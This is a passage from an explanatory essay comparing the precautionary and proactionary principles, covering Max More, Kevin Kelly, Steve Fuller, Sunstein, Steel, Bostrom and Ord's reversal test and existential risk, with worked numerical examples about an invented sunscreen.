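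The fourth charge combines two complaints, that precaution ignores the benefits of technology and that it favours nature over humanity. The first does not apply to the Commission's officials, who have to consider benefits. In support of the second, More cited the biochemist Bruce Ames, who had found that almost all the dangerous chemicals people are exposed to are natural, while public fear is mostly about synthetic ones. But More conceded in his 2005 lecture that the principle does not explicitly favour nature and that he was objecting to how people used it. His complaint is therefore about activists, and a regulator could apply the same text equally to natural and artificial chemicals.

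The charge that the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof is accurate for the Wingspread statement. It is accurate for the Commission's version only for products that already need approval, and it is wrong for the Rio version. More thought the shift was illegitimate because it let activists impose their values without evidence and without being held responsible for the results. For example, he thought campaigners against pesticide residues had not considered that restricting pesticides might raise cancer rates.

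Finally, More argued that precaution conflicts with the common law, the rules English and American judges have built up case by case. Under the common law, people pay for the injuries they cause, and their liability grows with how foreseeable the risk was. More compared a precautionary ban to a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops someone before a trial, except that no court is involved and nobody has to compensate people harmed by the ban. The comparison fits the absolute rule and any version officials use to keep a product off the market, but not labels, monitoring or research, which are also precautionary measures. The same objection would apply to ordinary drug approval, which few people regard as a departure from sensible law.

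More (2010) later criticized a different wording of the precautionary principle in *Perils, Part 2*. This wording, from a 1999 article in *Nature* by Søren Holm and John Harris, requires people to prevent serious or irreversible harm even if "the causal link is weak and the harm is unlikely to occur". Holm and Harris also opposed the principle, so More was attacking a version written by fellow critics. His list of the principle's faults now also included vagueness and an opening for corruption, since regulators can demand as much testing as they like from whichever company they choose.

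The complaint about vagueness is fair, but it weakens some of the others, because a rule that officials can read in almost any way does not always commit them to the worst case. More tried to answer this objection in the 2013 chapter. He wrote that the principle, taken literally, would have prohibited aspirin, aeroplanes and penicillin, and asked, "if we do not take it literally, how can it guide our decisions?" The Commission's guidelines are a reasonable answer, since they tell officials what to compare and in what order without prohibiting any of those things. More also wrote in the chapter that people need not reach full scientific certainty before acting against a danger, which is very nearly what Rio's Principle 15 says.

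### The sunscreen under the proactionary principle

More would begin judging the invented sunscreen by comparing the harms on both sides. Selling it during the three years of testing would prevent 3 × 500 = 1,500 cancers. Testing it first avoids a 5% chance of lasting harm to 20,000 users, or an expected 0.05 × 20,000 = 1,000 people harmed. If a cancer and a case of lasting harm count equally, selling at once is better.

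For a chance of harm *p*, testing first pays only if

*p* × 20,000 > 1,500,

which means that *p* has to exceed 7.5%. The calculation assumes that without the tests nobody would notice the toxicity until three years had passed and all 20,000 people had been harmed.

The demand to be comprehensive matters because the answer depends on the alternatives. Suppose that hats and older sunscreens would prevent 400 of the 500 cancers anyway. Then three years of testing would lead to only 300 more cancers, the threshold would fall to 1.5%, and a 5% chance of harm would be more than enough to justify testing. The discount for adaptation raises the threshold. If doctors could cure half of the people harmed, the loss would be 10,000 instead of 20,000, and the threshold would double from 7.5% to 15%.

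Symmetry requires officials to take a cancer caused by sunlight as seriously as an illness caused by a nanoparticle. More joked in 2010 that environmentalists fought nuclear power but never warned people about sunbathing under "a gigantic, unshielded nuclear fusion reactor". The second component would require the 5% figure to come from toxicologists rather than newspaper stories, and a devil's advocate to challenge it. Dermatologists and people who burn easily would have a say, as would the company, and the process should be no more elaborate than necessary.

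Proportionality and respect for different values both support something between a ban and unrestricted sale. Suppose that 2,000 of the 20,000 users have fair skin or a family history of cancer, and that they account for 300 of the 500 cancers prevented each year. Selling only to them while the tests continue would prevent 900 cancers over three years, with an expected 100 people harmed, for a net gain of 800. Unrestricted sale would prevent 1,500 cancers, with an expected 1,000 people harmed, for a net gain of 500, so the limited sale does better than a ban or unrestricted sale. A label would let each of the 2,000 decide whether to take the risk, and a review when the results come in would satisfy the last component. An official following the European Commission's guidelines could easily have reached the same decision.

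So far this is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A 2007 post at Econlib identified "the great economic concept of opportunity cost" as the basis of More's whole discussion, since progress that people never see because someone blocked it is also a loss. A reader of Fight Aging! connected More's remarks on the common law with a formula by the American judge Learned Hand, under which omitting a precaution is reasonable if its burden is greater than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. For the sunscreen, the burden is 1,500 and that product is 1,000, which gives the same answer as before.

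The burden of proof matters when the probability is uncertain. Suppose the toxicologists can say only that the chance of harm is between 1% and 15%. A cost-benefit analyst might take the midpoint, 8%, and recommend testing, since the expected harm of 1,600 slightly exceeds the 1,500 cancers. Under the proactionary principle, the health authority has to show that the chance is above 7.5%. It can't, so the company may sell. Under Wingspread, the company has to show that the chance is low enough. It can't do that either, so it has to wait. If the probability were known to be 5% or 10%, the burden of proof would make no difference, because the expected harm could be compared directly with the 1,500 cancers.

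More told his audience in 2005 that the principle was not biased against either innovation or caution. That is a fair description of most of its components, but not of the first, which favours innovation whenever the evidence is insufficient. More went further in his 2013 chapter, writing that the greater the uncertainty, "the less justification there is for major policy changes". This is close to the reverse of the precautionary principle, because it makes uncertainty a reason to put off policy changes, including new restrictions.

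Two other components depart from cost-benefit analysis less visibly. The proportionality rule requires a threat to be both significantly probable and severe before anyone may consider a restriction, but More never said what counts as significant. A product might have a 1% chance of harming a million people, and three years of testing might rule out that harm but result in 1,500 cancers. An analyst would choose to test because the expected harm is 10,000 people, but an official who thought 1% insignificant would never calculate it. The ranking rules also depart from cost-benefit analysis, by putting proven threats before hypothetical ones. If a hypothetical threat has a 5% chance of harming 20,000 people, the expected harm is already only a twentieth of that number. Ranking the threat lower because it is hypothetical counts the same doubt twice.

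### Kevin Kelly and testing in use

Kevin Kelly, a founder of *Wired* who had spoken at the Extropy Institute's 1997 conference, reworked the principle in *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, a post on his blog, The Technium. He added the hyphen to distinguish his version from More's and admitted that More might not recognise it. Kelly focused on how people find out what a technology does, whereas More had mainly addressed how they should decide about it.

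Kelly argued that tests before release catch only direct effects. People worried that the first cars would explode or that their brakes would fail. The larger harms came from exhaust fumes, deaths on the road, traffic jams and long commutes, and these appeared only once many people were driving. Technologies also combine with one another, and users keep changing them. He concluded that nobody can ever declare a technology "proven safe", and that the right response to a new idea is to try it immediately and then keep testing it for as long as it exists.

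Kevin Kelly reduced Max More's ten components to five "Pro-Actions". People should anticipate problems by every available means, including science fiction; assess a technology continuously while it is in use; rank risks, including natural ones; compensate harm quickly and in proportion to the actual damage; and redirect harmful technologies instead of prohibiting them. His example of redirection was the insecticide DDT, which he wanted used to protect households against malaria instead of being sprayed on crops from the air. He thought bans only move a technology elsewhere, and cited genetically modified crops that had moved to other continents.

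Kelly, like More, attacked the most extreme version of precaution. He wrote that all versions require people to show that a technology does no harm before anyone adopts it, but Rio and the Commission's guidelines do not require this. His remedy does, however, require more of innovators after launch than More's early versions did. A company selling the sunscreen would have to monitor its users indefinitely, with special attention to groups who might be more sensitive, and compensate anyone it injured. If monitoring revealed the toxicity after 5,000 people had been harmed instead of 20,000, the expected number of people harmed would fall from 1,000 to 250. If the illness took ten years to appear, monitoring would reveal it too late to help most of the people affected. Continuous testing therefore works best for harms that appear early and stop when people stop using the product.

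Kelly repeated the argument in his 2010 book *What Technology Wants*. In a discussion of the book, also titled *What Technology Wants*, Reagle writes that Kelly admired how the Amish consider a technology's dangers before adopting it. Kelly did not think humanity as a whole could copy them by waiting 50 or 100 years to see how the technology turned out for others, because somebody has to go first.

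More's 2013 chapter is closer to Kelly's version than to More's own earlier ones. It also has five "Pro-Actions", adds swift restitution by whoever is responsible for a harm, and treats the daily use of a technology as a continuing large-scale experiment. More still allowed restrictions that were narrow and proportionate, and he accepted that companies might test products thoroughly before releasing them.

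### Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipińska

In *The proactionary imperative* (2014), the sociologist Steve Fuller and the lawyer Veronika Lipińska, both then at the University of Warwick, turned the principle into a political programme. They presented the choice between precaution and proaction as the main ideological divide of the twenty-first century. More had mostly wanted governments to leave innovators alone, whereas Fuller wanted a welfare state that encourages its citizens to take risks.

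In *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State*, Fuller (2014) argued that people today live better because earlier generations made risky and sometimes violent experiments, and that they owe it to those generations to take comparable risks themselves. The new experiments would improve on the earlier ones through better monitoring, publicity about the results, and adequate compensation for people who are hurt. In the Breakthrough Institute interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, he said that he and Lipińska favoured a "right" or "duty" for citizens to be active in science. He also said that people who believe in precaution tend to see irreversible loss where he would see damage that can be compensated.

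Fuller would keep precaution as a "side constraint" on a generally proactionary policy, with the burden of proof on those who wanted to apply it in a particular case. He described this as roughly the reverse of European law. In *The Proactionary Principle*, a short Breakthrough Institute article, he mentioned a plan to put research ships just outside territorial waters, where volunteers could contract to join experiments too risky for ordinary ethics boards. He thought this would serve science only if the organisers published all the results, good and bad.

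A duty to take risks goes well beyond More's principle. More's eighth component would let a cautious person read the label and decide not to buy the sunscreen. If citizens had a duty to take part in experiments, that person would at least have to justify refusing. Fuller saw some of this difficulty, and called the fate of people who wish to remain "unenhanced" a bigger threat than the loss of jobs to robots.

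Compensation would change who bears the loss from the sunscreen, but the expected number of people harmed would still be 1,000. It would also require a fund large enough for 20,000 claims at once, because the particle harms either all 20,000 people or none of them. In *Book Review Symposium*, published in the journal *Sociology*, David and Meredith (2016) objected to the book's trust in entrepreneurs who know what they are doing. They argued that even if that trust were justified, it would not disprove the value of expertise outside the market.

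## Who must prove what, and what delay costs

Max More complained that supporters of precaution forget the harm a restriction can do. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein went further, arguing that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk to health or the environment. Someone who followed it consistently could neither regulate nor refrain from regulating. Sunstein returned to the argument in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005).

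### The charge of paralysis

Sunstein aimed the argument only at strong versions of the precautionary principle. The version he attacked requires regulation whenever there is a scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation would be expensive. He thought no reasonable person could object to weak versions such as the Rio Declaration's, and he found the European Commission's guidelines generally sensible. But he objected to their rule that health takes precedence over economic considerations, since a very slight gain in health can cost an enormous amount.

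One of his examples was arsenic in American drinking water. The Clinton administration had wanted to lower the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. The change would cost over $200 million a year and save between 5 and 112 lives annually, at $1.8 million to $40 million per life. A supporter of precaution would presumably choose the lower limit and accept the cost. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency said that expensive clean-ups had already forced some water companies to close, and that their customers had dug wells containing even more arsenic. If the new limit had the same effect, it would also create a possible health risk, so the strong principle would forbid it.

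Sunstein described two ways restrictions do harm. They can deprive people of a benefit, as when long testing keeps a good medicine from patients, or push people towards a substitute with its own dangers. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. When the United States tried to ban asbestos, a court noted that many of the likely substitutes also caused cancer. After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet government moved 400,000 people away from the fallout. Sunstein was not sure that the radiation they avoided would have been worse for them than the anxiety, depression and suicides that came with the move.

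Sunstein thought the simpler objection, that precaution costs too much, was incomplete because people sensibly pay extra to avoid a disaster. Most would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the average loss from the gamble is only $19.80. A government that shared this attitude would spend more on precaution than average losses could justify. But the attitude doesn't help when insuring against one possible disaster would expose people to another.

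Sunstein argued that the strong principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some of the risks and ignore others. They mind losing what they have more than missing an equal gain, and they tend to believe that nature is harmless. Vivid dangers come to mind more easily than dull ones. People also neglect how unlikely a bad outcome is and overlook the side effects of regulation. This would explain why Europe took precautions against hormones in beef while the United States took more against mad cow disease. In Sunstein's view, no country can be cautious about everything, so each is cautious about the risks it happens to notice.

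### Precaution against longer lives

John Harris and Søren Holm of the University of Manchester made a similar argument in a dispute about ageing. The philosopher Walter Glannon had suggested that people may age for evolutionary reasons. In *Extending the human life span* (Glannon, 2002), he warned that genetic changes to slow ageing could, over many generations, shift harmful mutations from late in life to earlier stages. People in the distant future might then fall ill and die younger. He thought this possibility was a reason to pause before using life-extending technology on a large scale.

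Harris and Holm (2002), in *Extending Human Lifespan and the Precautionary Paradox*, replied that the pause would itself cause deaths. They used Glannon's example of sickle cell disease. One copy of the gene variant protects against malaria, and two copies cause the disease. If researchers hesitate to remove the variant because it is useful, thousands of people will die of sickle cell disease in the meantime. Harris and Holm called this "the paradox of precaution". Pausing life-extension research would likewise let people die of diseases of old age that the research might have cured, in order to protect remote descendants who may never be in danger. The paradox shows that both choices carry a risk of death, but not which risk is greater.

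They also argued that precaution leads to an infinite regress. Before farmers grow a genetically modified crop, someone should test whether its genes spread to other plants, which takes a large field trial. But the trial might spread the genes too, so the principle forbids it, then forbids the smaller trial that should have come first, and eventually forbids the laboratory work. The rule would therefore stop research at the start, when people know least. This argument applies to a rule that the slightest theoretical possibility of harm can trigger, but not to one that weighs the size of the risk, because a few plants in a sealed laboratory are much less likely to spread their genes than a field of them.

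Harris and Holm called their target version "fairly weak" and claimed that their argument also defeated any stronger one. But the version they attacked, which More later quoted, covers even unlikely harms and sets no limit on cost. The Rio Declaration's version is weaker, and their argument does not defeat it.

### Steel's reply

The philosopher of science Daniel Steel combined these criticisms into a dilemma in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). He wrote that critics call a weak version of the principle trivial, since nobody sensible demands complete certainty before acting, and a strong version incoherent, since it forbids the precautions it recommends. Steel wanted to defend the principle but thought that most existing defences failed.

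One defence is to apply the principle only to dangers supported by a minimum amount of evidence. This excludes fanciful dangers, but the contradiction returns whenever the precaution's side effects also meet that minimum, as the arsenic in private wells may well have done.

Per Sandin tried another defence in *A Paradox Out of Context* (2006), arguing that a precaution is always against a particular danger. On his view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is guarding against infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Holm (2006), in *Reply to Sandin*, denied that attention to context dispels the paradox. Steel also rejected the defence. He saw no good reason to ignore a serious and plausible harm just because it was not the one the surgeon had in mind.

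A third defence relies on the common belief that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. On this view, a company that sells a poison does something worse than a government that keeps a useful product off the market. Steel answered that a government also acts when it regulates, so any harm a regulation causes is harm done, and the belief counts against the regulation.

Steel's own version of the principle has three parts. The first is that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction against a serious environmental threat. This is close to Rio, but Steel used it to rule out any decision method that would let scientific uncertainty cause endless delay. The second part is three blanks to fill in for each case: how bad the harm must be, how much evidence is needed, and what precaution follows. The third is proportionality, which Steel divided into consistency and efficiency. A precaution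 is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also recommend against it, and efficient if it is the least costly of the consistent precautions.

In the invented sunscreen example, unrestricted sale might harm 20,000 people, and a three-year ban would leave 1,500 cancers unprevented. Selling only to the 2,000 people who need it most would put them at risk and leave 600 cancers unprevented.

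Suppose an official applies the principle to any option that may seriously harm more than 1,000 people. It then forbids unrestricted sale, limited sale and the ban, which is the paralysis Sunstein describes. Steel would conclude that this version cannot justify any of the three and that the official needs a different one. If the threshold is 5,000 people, the principle forbids only unrestricted sale. Limited sale and the ban are both consistent with the principle, and efficiency favours limited sale because it leaves 600 cancers unprevented, compared with 1,500 under the ban.

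This answers the charge of incoherence, because an official who checks for consistency will never recommend and forbid the same thing. It also considers the risks on every side, as Sunstein urged regulators to do, although he proposed no rule for doing so. It doesn't need an exact probability, which is useful when nobody has one. But much now depends on how the official fills in the blanks. Nothing in the example explains why the limit should be 5,000 people instead of 1,000, and someone who wanted a particular result could look for a limit that produced it.

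### Bostrom and Ord's reversal test

Another way to escape paralysis is to apply the principle only to new activities. The Wingspread statement's burden of proof has this effect, because things stay as they are if nobody can prove anything. Supporters then need a reason to favour the existing situation, and Sunstein suspected their real reason was dislike of loss.

In 2006 Nick Bostrom and his Oxford colleague Toby Ord published *The Reversal Test*, which offers a way to check for bias towards the status quo. Their main example was human intelligence. Suppose a safe treatment would make everyone slightly more intelligent, and somebody objects that the overall consequences would be bad. The next step is to ask the objector whether making everyone slightly less intelligent would be an improvement. Almost nobody thinks so. But if a rise and a fall would both make things worse, the present level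 must be better than any level close to it. That would be a remarkable coincidence, because nobody chose the present level. The objector therefore owes an explanation, and without one, other people have reason to suspect status quo bias.

In some cases there is a good explanation, such as that evolution may already have brought a trait close to its best level. A much larger or smaller heart would probably be worse, and it isn't biased to think so. Bostrom and Ord accepted this kind of argument in principle but doubted that it applied to intelligence. Natural selection favoured traits that helped people reproduce in past environments, which may differ from the traits that make their lives go well now. A bigger brain used to mean a greater need for food and more dangerous births, but both are now much smaller problems in rich countries.

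Change can itself be expensive or risky. A country that drives on the left may have an excellent reason not to switch, even if it has no reason to think the left is better. Bostrom and Ord addressed this with a second thought experiment, the double reversal test. A chemical in the water supply will lower everyone's intelligence, so people take a permanent treatment that exactly offsets the loss. Years later the chemical begins to disappear, and intelligence will rise above its old level unless someone adds more to the water. Few people would want to do that. Since intelligence will now rise if nothing is done, someone who still objects to the increase can no longer appeal to the expense or risk of making a change.

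Long-standing customs and institutions may deserve a presumption similar to the one for evolved traits. People have tried them under many conditions, and they may solve problems that nobody remembers. The presumption is weaker when conditions have changed, and weaker still when the people who suffered from an arrangement had no power to alter it.

The test works best for things that can go up or down, such as intelligence, lifespan or the number of years a regulator spends testing a drug. It puts the burden of proof on whoever defends the present level. Someone who thinks both longer and shorter drug testing would be bad, for example, has to explain why the present length is right, so the test can expose a bias in favour of existing regulations as well as a bias against new technology. It is less useful for deciding whether to release a new kind of self-copying organism, because releasing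 one has no opposite.

### Late warnings, false alarms and slow drugs

Evidence that people often react too late to real dangers supports precaution, while evidence that they often restrict things that turn out to be harmless supports More's proactionary principle. The best-known collection of late reactions is *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in 2001. Its fourteen case studies examine when somebody first gave a credible warning, what the authorities did, and what followed. Sunstein cited the collection for its examples of governments that had responded too slowly to real risks, including asbestos, sulphur dioxide, the petrol additive MTBE and the drug DES. A British factory inspector reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain did not ban the last common form of the mineral until 1999.

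Doctors prescribed DES, a synthetic hormone, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. A 1953 trial found that it didn't work, but American doctors kept prescribing it until 1971, when researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it. If the law had required proof that the drug worked, doctors could have stopped using it eighteen years earlier, before anyone suspected cancer. The case supports placing a burden of proof on the manufacturer, but what was missing was proof that the drug worked, not proof that it was safe.

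The agency chose hazards that turned out to be real, so its case studies can show the harm that delay caused in those instances, but not how often early warnings are right. The collection would omit any equally credible warnings about products that proved harmless.

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner looked for such false alarms in a chapter of the second volume of *Late Lessons*, published in 2013. They examined 88 cases that people had described as needless precaution and judged only four to be genuine false alarms: the 1976 American vaccination campaign against swine flu, restrictions on saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and the response to southern leaf blight, a corn disease. In the rest, they found that the danger was real, that scientists had not settled the question, that no government had regulated, or that the dispute was about trading one risk for another.

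Four out of 88, about 4.5%, is weaker support for precaution than it sounds, because it is the proportion of complaints that the two researchers upheld, and Tickner was a well-known supporter of the principle. Finding out how often precautionary measures are needless would require a list of all such measures, or a random sample of them. The method also leaves unsettled cases out of the count of false alarms, even if people have been paying for a restriction for decades. And it cannot detect useful products that companies never developed because the rules discouraged them.

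The figures most often quoted against slow drug approval come from a 1985 article by Dale Gieringer in the *Cato Journal*, a libertarian publication. He compared the United States with countries that approved new medicines sooner. He estimated that the stricter American system prevented 5,000 casualties per decade, or 10,000 in the worst case, while its delays led to the loss of between 21,000 and 120,000 lives per decade. On these figures, between two and 24 lives were lost to delay for every casualty prevented. The basic calculation multiplies the number of lives a drug saves each year by the number of years patients waited for it, so a two-year delay to a drug that saves 10,000 lives a year results in 20,000 deaths.

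This method has the opposite bias to the European agency's, because it starts with drugs now known to be effective. Regulators had to judge those drugs alongside others that did nothing and a few that were dangerous. One of the dangerous drugs was thalidomide, which Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve in the early 1960s. In other countries it caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. Any estimate of what caution achieves depends heavily on the assumed number of disasters of that size. Estimates based on approved drugs also leave out bad drugs that companies never submitted because they expected them to fail the tests, and good drugs that companies never developed because the tests cost too much. Both groups are hard to count.

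The law treated asbestos and new drugs differently. Nobody had to show that asbestos was safe before selling it, so its critics had to prove that it was dangerous. The usual mistake under that rule is to act too late. Drug companies must prove that their own products are safe, and the usual mistake under that rule is to approve too late. Each history shows the error we would expect from its rule. Comparing the two rules would require knowing how often new products of a given kind are dangerous, and how much damage they do before anybody notices.

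### How far the two principles converge

In *Knowing and acting*, Holbrook and Briggle (2013) argued that the precautionary and proactionary principles are much closer than More suggested. Nobody on the proactionary side wants to release completely unknown chemicals, and nobody on the precautionary side wants to shut down all industry. Both sides want some assessment before action and accept that people learn things by acting that they cannot learn from assessment. Holbrook and Briggle placed the two principles on a single scale of how much people should know before they act, with a caricature of each principle at the ends.

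Holbrook and Briggle added that people can use either principle to support almost any decision. For an environmentalist, the worst result of fracking (breaking up underground rock to release oil and gas) is polluted water, while for an investor it is a poor return. Both could claim to be taking precautions while recommending opposite policies. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, was cautious about fracking but enthusiastic about wind and solar power. On a cynical reading, people use the principles only to disguise decisions they have already made for other reasons. Holbrook and Briggle preferred a more hopeful reading, in which the principles give people a way to discuss what they value, as long as nobody expects a principle to make the decision for them.

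In 2010 the US Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues took a middle position in its report on synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological parts and organisms. In a passage that Beyleveld and Brownsword quote in *Emerging Technologies, Extreme Uncertainty, and the Principle of Rational Precautionary Reasoning*, the commission rejected both pursuing progress "without limits or due regard for public or environmental safety" and blocking it "until all possible risks are known and neutralized". It recommended "prudent vigilance", which means assessing likely benefits and risks both before and after a project starts.

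Few people held either of the positions the US bioethics commission rejected. Max More accepted proportionate restrictions, and the European Commission had ruled out aiming for zero risk. Both could have endorsed prudent vigilance, which means that officials keep assessing but leaves open what they should do when the assessment is inconclusive.

### When the evidence is missing

Holbrook and Briggle wanted to discuss a "burden of risk" instead of the burden of proof. People would decide, case by case, who should pay for reducing the uncertainty, who should bear the risk of which harms, and who should put things right afterwards. These are useful questions, and the answers could divide the work among several parties. But somebody still has to decide whether the product can be sold while the discussion goes on.

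In *Knowledge kills action*, another version of their paper, Holbrook and Briggle give the example of fracking. Texas and Pennsylvania let companies continue and dealt with problems along the way, while New York imposed a moratorium until it had studied the effects. All three states faced the same general uncertainty about the technique, but their geology and politics differ, so the burden of proof was probably not the only reason for their different choices.

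How much the burden matters depends on the standard of proof, meaning how sure the side that bears it has to be. Let *q* be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the sunscreen is dangerous enough to justify testing it before sale. Let *s* be the standard of proof, which is at least one half. If the company bears the burden, it may sell only when *q* is at most 1 − *s*. If the health authority bears it, the authority may stop the sale only when *q* is at least *s*. The two rules therefore give different answers whenever

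1 − *s* < *q* < *s*.

With a standard of 95%, the two principles disagree for every value of *q* between 5% and 95%, which covers most cases where anyone would call the evidence uncertain. With a standard of 60%, they disagree only between 40% and 60%, and at 50% the disagreement disappears, because each side only has to show that it is more likely to be right than wrong. So Holbrook and Briggle are right when the evidence is good or the standard of proof is modest, but the principles still lead to opposite decisions when the evidence is poor and the standard is high. Neither More nor the Wingspread statement set a standard, so the size of the range over which the principles disagree remained unclear in the debate.

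The burden of proof also affects who looks for evidence. A company that cannot sell its sunscreen until the tests are finished has a strong reason to pay for them quickly. If it can sell in the meantime, it has less reason to look for harm, and an underfunded health authority may never find it. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, whom Sunstein cites, favoured placing the burden on the proponent because the proponent is in the best position to produce the information, though he recognised the danger of overregulation. Another weakness is that the company running the tests profits from a favourable result.

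Sometimes there is so little evidence that even *q* is a guess. Beyleveld and Brownsword propose a rule for what they call extreme uncertainty, when regulators can say only that the probability of harm is more than zero and less than one. They accept most of the criticism of the precautionary principle, including that regulators must weigh the value of what people would give up. But under their rule, regulators act rationally in preventing a harm if they judge that it would be worse than losing the benefit unnecessarily.

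The rule would probably favour testing the sunscreen first, because lasting harm to 20,000 people is worse than 1,500 cancers. But testing first could do more harm than selling. If the chance of toxicity were 1%, the expected harm from selling would be 200 people, compared with 1,500 cancers from the delay. Max More would let the company sell, since nobody could show that the danger was significantly probable. The case for preventing the harm grows stronger as the possible loss grows relative to the benefit. If the particle might harm 20 million people instead of 20,000, even a chance of one in 10,000 would mean an expected 2,000 people harmed, more than the 1,500 cancers that would result from three years of testing.

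## Harms that cannot be undone

If the invented sunscreen turned out to be toxic, the company could withdraw it, doctors could treat the victims, and regulators would know more about the next nanoparticle. Nobody could do any of this after an accident that killed everyone. In 2002, Bostrom gave this as his first reason for treating existential risks as a separate category, writing that "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." People had learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters by trial and error, because these had happened many times and left survivors.

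### Learning by acting

More relied on this kind of learning. In version 1.2 of the proactionary principle, he wrote that being proactive includes "learning by acting", and that people who halt a technology lose the chance to learn from diverse experiments. He preferred to deal with bad side effects through compensation and repair, but after an extinction there would be nobody to compensate. Two years before More's first draft, Bostrom had also called for a "proactive approach", but he meant nearly the opposite. He wanted people to foresee new dangers, act decisively to prevent them, and accept the moral and economic costs.

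More could reply that people often learn about a large danger from a small trial. In an example from Bostrom's paper, Australian researchers who wanted a contraceptive virus for controlling mice accidentally made a form of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. The experiment showed that a similar change might make human smallpox deadlier. But the researchers soon published their work, so anyone who wanted a deadlier smallpox could learn from it too. Small trials also reveal less about dangers that appear only at full scale. For example, tests on a machine less intelligent than its testers may reveal little about a machine more intelligent than they are.

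Natural events sometimes provide evidence about whether a technology could cause irreversible harm, but there is no such evidence for machines more intelligent than people. A few physicists had speculated that particle accelerators might create a black hole or a strange form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Cosmic rays collide at far higher energies than any accelerator can reach, and these collisions have not destroyed the Earth. Bostrom found this reassuring but not conclusive, since something other than energy might matter.

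Steve Fuller, the sociologist who had turned More's principle into a political programme, rejected Bostrom's starting point. In an essay for the transhumanist think tank IEET, he called Bostrom's attitude to risk "precautionary rather than proactionary" and thought a disaster was much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it. In another IEET essay, he argued that people do not have the power to annihilate humanity and can recover from their mistakes. If he is right, people can always keep learning by trial and error, though the errors might be terrible. But he would need to be extremely confident of this to treat the danger of extinction as small compared with ordinary dangers.

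### Two threats under More's rules

Suppose officials in 2005 can deal with only one of two threats. One is a technology with a 0.1% chance of killing all 6.5 billion people some decades later, or 6.5 million expected deaths (0.001 × 6.5 billion). The other is a disease that will certainly kill one million people next year. Five rules in More's 2005 text are relevant to this choice.

| Rule in version 1.2 | Threat it puts first |
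|---|---|
| Known and proven before hypothetical | The disease |
| Immediate before distant | The disease |
| More certain before less certain | The disease |
| Highest expectation value | Extinction |
| Irreversible or lasting before passing | Extinction |

Max More put the last three rules in a single clause. He wanted decision makers to choose the measure with the best expected value, and told them to find it "by giving priority to more certain over less certain threats". Expected value already accounts for uncertainty, so this counts the same doubt twice, and here it selects the smaller number. Irreversibility is less clear-cut. The million deaths from disease are irreversible for the people who die, but humanity would recover.

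The proportionality rule could make the ranking unnecessary, because a 0.1% probability may not count as significant. If it does count, the rule's discount for adaptation favours acting against the risk, since nobody can adapt to extinction.

The threat of extinction causes more expected deaths than the disease whenever its probability exceeds 1 million ÷ 6.5 billion, or about one in 6,500. By this measure, the disease is the greater threat only if Fuller is more than 99.98% sure that the technology could not kill everyone. The choice also depends on how much officials can reduce each threat. If they can cure the disease completely but only reduce the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 0.09%, curing the disease saves a million lives and reducing the risk saves an expected 650,000. It is then reasonable to prioritize the proven threat, but only because its remedy works better.

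The ranking works fairly well for the side effects of pesticides and medicines. Max More could have fixed it for larger dangers by putting threats to everyone's survival first, but he did not do so in any version of his principle.

The Wingspread statement initially gives a simpler answer. The technology threatens human health, so its developers have to show that it is safe. The Rio Declaration's wording, if applied to human survival, would also allow cost-effective measures without proof of harm. Both are harder to apply if giving up the technology might also be fatal.

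### The least bad worst outcome

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to identify the situations in which extreme caution is reasonable. His starting point was maximin, a rule that tells people to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule it is absurd, because nobody would ever cross a road. Gardiner took three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and added a fourth:

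1. The decision makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes, or good reason to discount the ones they have.
2. They care relatively little about anything they might gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options they reject could lead to outcomes they can hardly accept.
4. The outcomes they consider are realistic.

General AI probably met the first condition in 2006. Bostrom had written that it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%, but he called this a subjective opinion, and nobody had the data to calculate a better figure. People also disagreed about whether the danger was realistic.

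Two people who agree entirely about the danger, including the chance of extinction, can still differ on whether the second condition is met. Someone content with life as it is would give up little by avoiding general AI. A transhumanist who expected it to end disease and ageing would give up a great deal, so for that person the condition fails and maximin does not apply. The principle can therefore require the first person to stop the research and give the second no guidance.

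The cautious option also has to guarantee an acceptable minimum. A world without general AI could still suffer a nuclear war or an engineered plague, and Bostrom counted a permanent halt to technology as an existential disaster in itself. A moratorium fits Gardiner's conditions better than permanent relinquishment, because it postpones the gains instead of giving them up.

Bostrom had rejected maximin in 2002. People can never eliminate every existential risk, so the worst outcome of any option is extinction, and maximin would imply that everyone should "start partying as if there were no tomorrow". He suggested a rule of thumb called maxipok: maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", one that avoids existential disaster. People can use maxipok to choose sensibly even when no option is safe, but they need at least a rough idea of which option is safer. Gardiner designed his principle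 for people who may not have one.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about the central environmental cases. It offers several precautionary practices from navigation that together match those intuitions better, and argues that these practices cannot be ranked from weak to strong. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) bases caution on risk avoidance rather than on missing probabilities. On that view, worse outcomes deserve extra weight, though not necessarily all the weight, even when people know the exact probabilities. A 0.1% chance of extinction could then count for more than 6.5 million expected deaths, without requiring people to ignore possible gains.

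### Catastrophes on every side

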